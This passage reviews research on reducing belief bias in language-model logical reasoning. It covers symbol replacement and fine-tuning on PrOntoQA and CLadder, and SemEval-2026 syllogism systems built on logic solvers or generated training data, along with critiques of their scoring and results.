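On PrOntoQA, accuracy on contradictory content improved greatly, from 61.5% to 83.75% with 100 answer-only examples and from 58% to 91.5% with 90% of the data. More training data also helped, although it had not when the input contained the familiar words.

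On CLadder, replacing events with symbols helped most with few training examples that included written reasoning. With the full training set, it made little difference because ordinary fine-tuning had already almost closed the gap. With 200 answer-only examples, it lowered accuracy on both kinds of unfamiliar content.

Gui and Ji state that replacement lowers accuracy on familiar content by no more than 3%. This is true for the full training sets, but on PrOntoQA the drop was 11 or 12 points with 100 examples and 5 to 7 points with 200. The drop may not mean that the model reasons worse. Ordinary fine-tuning produced near-perfect scores on familiar questions because the model could answer from memory, and replacing events with letters removes that help. Still, a user whose questions are nearly all familiar would get more wrong answers from a model trained on a small lettered set.

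### The larger model's share of the work

The paper's abstract says that 3-billion-parameter models can outperform larger ones with only 100 training samples. But GPT-4o-mini has to rewrite every question for the small model, including the test questions. The comparison is also uneven because GPT-4o was not fine-tuned and answered the questions in their original wording. When it wrote out its reasoning, GPT-4o scored 80.25% on contradictory PrOntoQA questions. This was 3.5 points below the small model trained on 100 answer-only examples, a difference that could be due to chance. On meaningless CLadder questions, GPT-4o with worked examples scored 74.41%, slightly higher than the small model with 200 training examples.

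Testing GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B without fine-tuning on the lettered questions would separate the effect of the rewriting from that of the fine-tuning. If either did nearly as well as the fine-tuned model, most of the benefit would come from the rewriting.

The scores also suggest that the replacement is imperfect. Once letters have replaced the events, familiar and contradictory questions should look alike, so a model should do equally well on both. Yet after answer-only training on the full PrOntoQA set, the model scored 99.25% on familiar questions and 91.5% on contradictory ones. Either the two sets differ in structure, or GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes replacing events when the words clash with common knowledge. In the second case, some of the content effect would occur during the replacement instead of the reasoning. Gui and Ji assume that identifying events is almost free of bias,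 but they support this only with the final accuracy and give no error rate for the replacement.

Even one of the corrected examples that guide GPT-4o-mini contains a mistake. It asks whether 127 is not real, and its rules include "Every real number is real". "Real number" and "real" have separate placeholders, but the rewritten question uses the one for "real number" where it should use the one for "real". The answer happens to be the same, but with other rules, merging two properties in this way could make a false statement true.

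Gui and Ji acknowledge that the method depends on identifying events accurately and may need more examples where event boundaries are unclear. They tested it only on yes-or-no reasoning tasks. They also warn that it may remove useful context, which could lower performance on tasks that require understanding a text.

### A competition on syllogisms

A logic solver does the reasoning in place of the model. Many teams tried this in the 2026 competition on syllogisms, Task 11 of SemEval, a series of language processing contests. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, labelled for validity and plausibility. In one, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, so the correct answer is "invalid".

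The competition had four subtasks. In one, systems judged validity in English. In another, they also had to pick out the relevant premises from irrelevant ones. The other two repeated these tasks in 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The table compares the best scores, listed in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, with those of *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, whose system used a solver and small models.

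| Subtask | Best score | Teams with that score | UFAL-CUNI score | UFAL-CUNI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | At least nine | 39.08 | 95.29 |
| English, irrelevant premises | 100 | Habib_TAZ, YNU-NLP | 39.49 | 97.37 |
| 12 languages | 100 | Habib_TAZ, PA, ITLC | 31.45 | 93.75 |
| 12 languages, irrelevant premises | 97.18 | PA | 45.20 | 84.90 |

UFAL-CUNI got its highest score where its accuracy was lowest, because the score depends heavily on the content effect. SemEval describes the ranking as the ratio of accuracy to content effect, which would be undefined for a system with no content effect. The teams' papers give a logarithmic formula instead. This formula defines the content effect as the average of four accuracy gaps: two between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility, and two between plausible and implausible arguments of equal validity.

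The English test had 191 syllogisms, or about 48 in each of the four groups. A single mistake lowers one group's accuracy by about 2.1 points, which makes CE about 1.06 and the score

99.48 / (1 + ln 2.06) ≈ 57.7

Two teams got exactly this result. They ranked just below a team that made four mistakes but scored 95.81 because its mistakes were spread evenly across the groups.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* shows how much of the measured content effect could be chance. If a system has the same true accuracy, a, on every group of N syllogisms, its expected content effect is still about

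200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

For a = 0.98 and N = 48, this is 2.3, enough to reduce the score to about 45. In a simulation, only four entries in the English subtask had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system would show. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which accurate systems were least biased.

### A prover in place of the model's judgment

The UFAL-CUNI system has Qwen3 4B translate each sentence of a syllogism into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and" and "not". For example, "All dogs are canines" becomes "for every x, if x is a dog, then x is a canine". The model writes the formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation common in mathematical texts, and a simple program converts them into the notation of Prover9, a theorem prover. Prover9 then searches for a proof of the conclusion. To find the relevant premises, the system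 removes one premise at a time and checks whether the proof still works.

The team tested variants of the system on 500 of the English training syllogisms:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.83 | 2.28 |
| Model writes directly in Prover9's notation | 85.97 | 12.23 |
| Model judges the formulas without Prover9 | 79.22 | 20.21 |
| Model judges the original syllogism | 84.17 | 14.67 |

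The model was less accurate when it judged its own formulas than when it judged the original sentences, so the improvement came from using Prover9 rather than from translation alone. The model's expectations may still have affected how it judged the formulas, because they contain readable names such as "electronicdevice" instead of letters. Prover9 treats such names as arbitrary labels.

Stronger models gain less from a solver. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* used Gemini 3 Flash, which got 98.43% of the English test right on its own. When the model rewrote the syllogisms in the form "All B are A" and a program looked up the pattern in a table of valid forms, accuracy rose to 100%. A table is enough because only 24 of the 256 possible forms are valid. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also reached a perfect English score with a table of the 24 forms.

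A perfect score partly reflects agreement with the competition's conventions. One training syllogism has the premises "no birds are fish" and "every bird is an animal" and the conclusion "some animals are birds." The competition assumes that every category has members, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. But the answer key marks the argument invalid because "birds" appears in all three statements, and a proper syllogism needs a middle term that appears only in the premises. ITLC's paper attributes a model's acceptance of a matching argument about bikes and vehicles to plausibility bias, but the model may have made a correct inference.

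Such items account for many of the UFAL-CUNI system's apparent errors. The system made 21 errors on the 500 training syllogisms, and the team attributes ten to wrong labels, nine to differences between kinds of logic and two to the system itself. In the test, six of ten errors came from differences between kinds of logic and four from the system itself.

### Errors in translation

A logic solver can misjudge an argument if the formulas it receives are wrong. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, measured the effect by having language models extract the structure of all 960 training syllogisms and a solver called Z3 judge their validity. Z3 makes no logical mistakes on problems this simple, but the combination was right only 74.7% of the time. It correctly judged 97.6% of the invalid arguments and 52.2% of the valid ones.

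A valid argument depends on every part being in place, so almost any mistake in translation breaks it. A mistake in an invalid argument seldom produces one of the few valid forms. These examples, all valid, show how the translation failed:

- "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass. The model missed the double negative and wrote that no humans are.
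- "All penguins belong to the class of birds" introduced the term "class of birds", which did not match "birds" in the conclusion.
- In the UFAL-CUNI system, "not composed of computers" became "noncomputer", a new label that Prover9 could not connect with "computer".

Z3's answers had a content effect of 26.28 on the competition's measure, though believability barely affected their accuracy. Accuracy on believable and unbelievable arguments differed by 3.4 points when the arguments were valid and 0.8 points when they were invalid. The measure also counts the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments, which was over 43 points for both believable and unbelievable ones.

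Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore used Z3 only as a tiebreaker. Five combinations of model and prompt voted on each argument, and Z3 decided when the vote was three to two. This happened in 76 of 960 cases. Z3 overturned the majority 30 times, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. The content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85, but this drop is smaller than the typical variation between the five parts of the data. In all 11 wrong reversals, Z3 rejected a valid argument, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. Unbelievable content may therefore make arguments harder to translate into logic, even though the solver ignores content.

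Languages other than English add problems. French uses "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so one premise in ITLC's French data was that every "chien" is a "chien". This left the argument with two terms instead of three, and the program rejected it. Having Gemini translate the arguments into English beforehand raised accuracy on the multilingual test from 96.88% to 100%.

Irrelevant premises can cause the opposite mistake, because a model that picks the wrong sentence as a premise may turn an invalid argument into a valid one. ITLC's system was right on only 90.63% of the multilingual arguments with irrelevant premises, even with the English step.

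Some sentences have no single correct translation into logic. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that some flowers are not plants or that none are. The UFAL-CUNI system used the first reading, while the answer key used the second. In everyday language, context often shows which meaning is intended, but a system that translates sentences with the content removed has less context to use.

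### Training on generated logic problems

Developers can also train a model on generated logic problems with random or meaningless content, so that it later needs neither symbol replacement nor a solver. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a program that generates syllogisms in all 256 forms. It fills them with related nouns such as "car" and "vehicle", unrelated nouns, or meaningless symbols, and rephrases some sentences. This expanded the English set from 960 examples to 23,524, and the multilingual set had 388,992.

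Every version of the system scored 100 on the English subtask, even without the added penalties for bias. Varied training data and a model already trained in natural language inference were evidently enough. In the multilingual subtask, the version without penalties got 91.15% right with a content effect of 8.29, and a bias penalty raised accuracy to 98.96%. The score became perfect when the team added examples from HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs on which models do poorly if they rely on shared words.

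The paper credits the meaningless symbols with much of the system's ability to generalise, but its results support this only weakly. With the bias penalty alone, the version trained without symbols was slightly more accurate (99.48%) than the version trained with them. When the system had more components, symbols raised accuracy from 98.44% to 99.48%. The test is so small that these differences amount to one or two answers.

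Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data in which placeholders replaced real-world entities. The model reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, and did better than the prompting methods the researchers tried. A stronger commercial model made one mistake, and a combination of the two made none. Since 96.34% accuracy corresponds to seven mistakes, the two models must have disagreed on eight questions. To get them all right, the combination had to use the smaller model's answer on one and the commercial model's answer on the other seven.

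These gains carry over to ordinary wording, at least for syllogisms. The test used phrases such as "every single" and "a portion of" instead of only "all" and "some". But the Habib_TAZ training data included the organisers' examples, so such phrases were not entirely new. The test also used the same family of logical forms, and neither system was tested on longer deductions or arguments about events. BERT's shortcuts on Zhang and colleagues' problems about Alice are a reason for caution, since those problems also had random content.

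### Costs and lost meaning

The methods differ in what they require each time someone asks a new question:

| Method | Needed for each question | Likely source of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol replacement and fine-tuning | A model to replace the events, and the fine-tuned model | Inconsistent letters or faulty reasoning |
| Translation and a solver | A model to translate, and the solver | Wrong formulas |
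| Training on generated problems | Only the trained model | Forms or wording unlike the training data |
| Activation steering | Access to the model's activations | Side effects on factual questions |

A model trained on generated problems takes the least compute to run, but it doesn't prove its answers. A solver can produce a proof that a person can check line by line. The UFAL-CUNI system uses a separate model call to translate each sentence, though translating the whole syllogism at once worked about as well.

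All methods that remove event names must first interpret them. Suppose the rule is "if the fire alarm rings, people evacuate", and everyone stayed in the building. It follows that the alarm did not ring. If "people evacuate" becomes D and "everyone stayed in the building" becomes M, the conclusion no longer follows, because nothing connects M with D. The translator has to recognise that M means "not D", which requires knowing what "evacuate" means.

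Questions about everyday causes require knowledge of the events involved, so replacing those events with placeholders like the ones in Yu and Zhou's tests can make the questions impossible to answer. Symbols work well for questions that state everything needed to answer them, such as those in PrOntoQA and CLadder.

A solver also cannot determine whether the premises are true. Given the rule that people fall asleep when the fire alarm rings, and the fact that the alarm is ringing, it will correctly derive that people fall asleep, but someone planning an evacuation needs to know that the rule is false. Gui and Ji's procedure keeps a list of what each placeholder stands for, so a system could check the logic with letters and then restore the words so that a person or a model can judge the premises.
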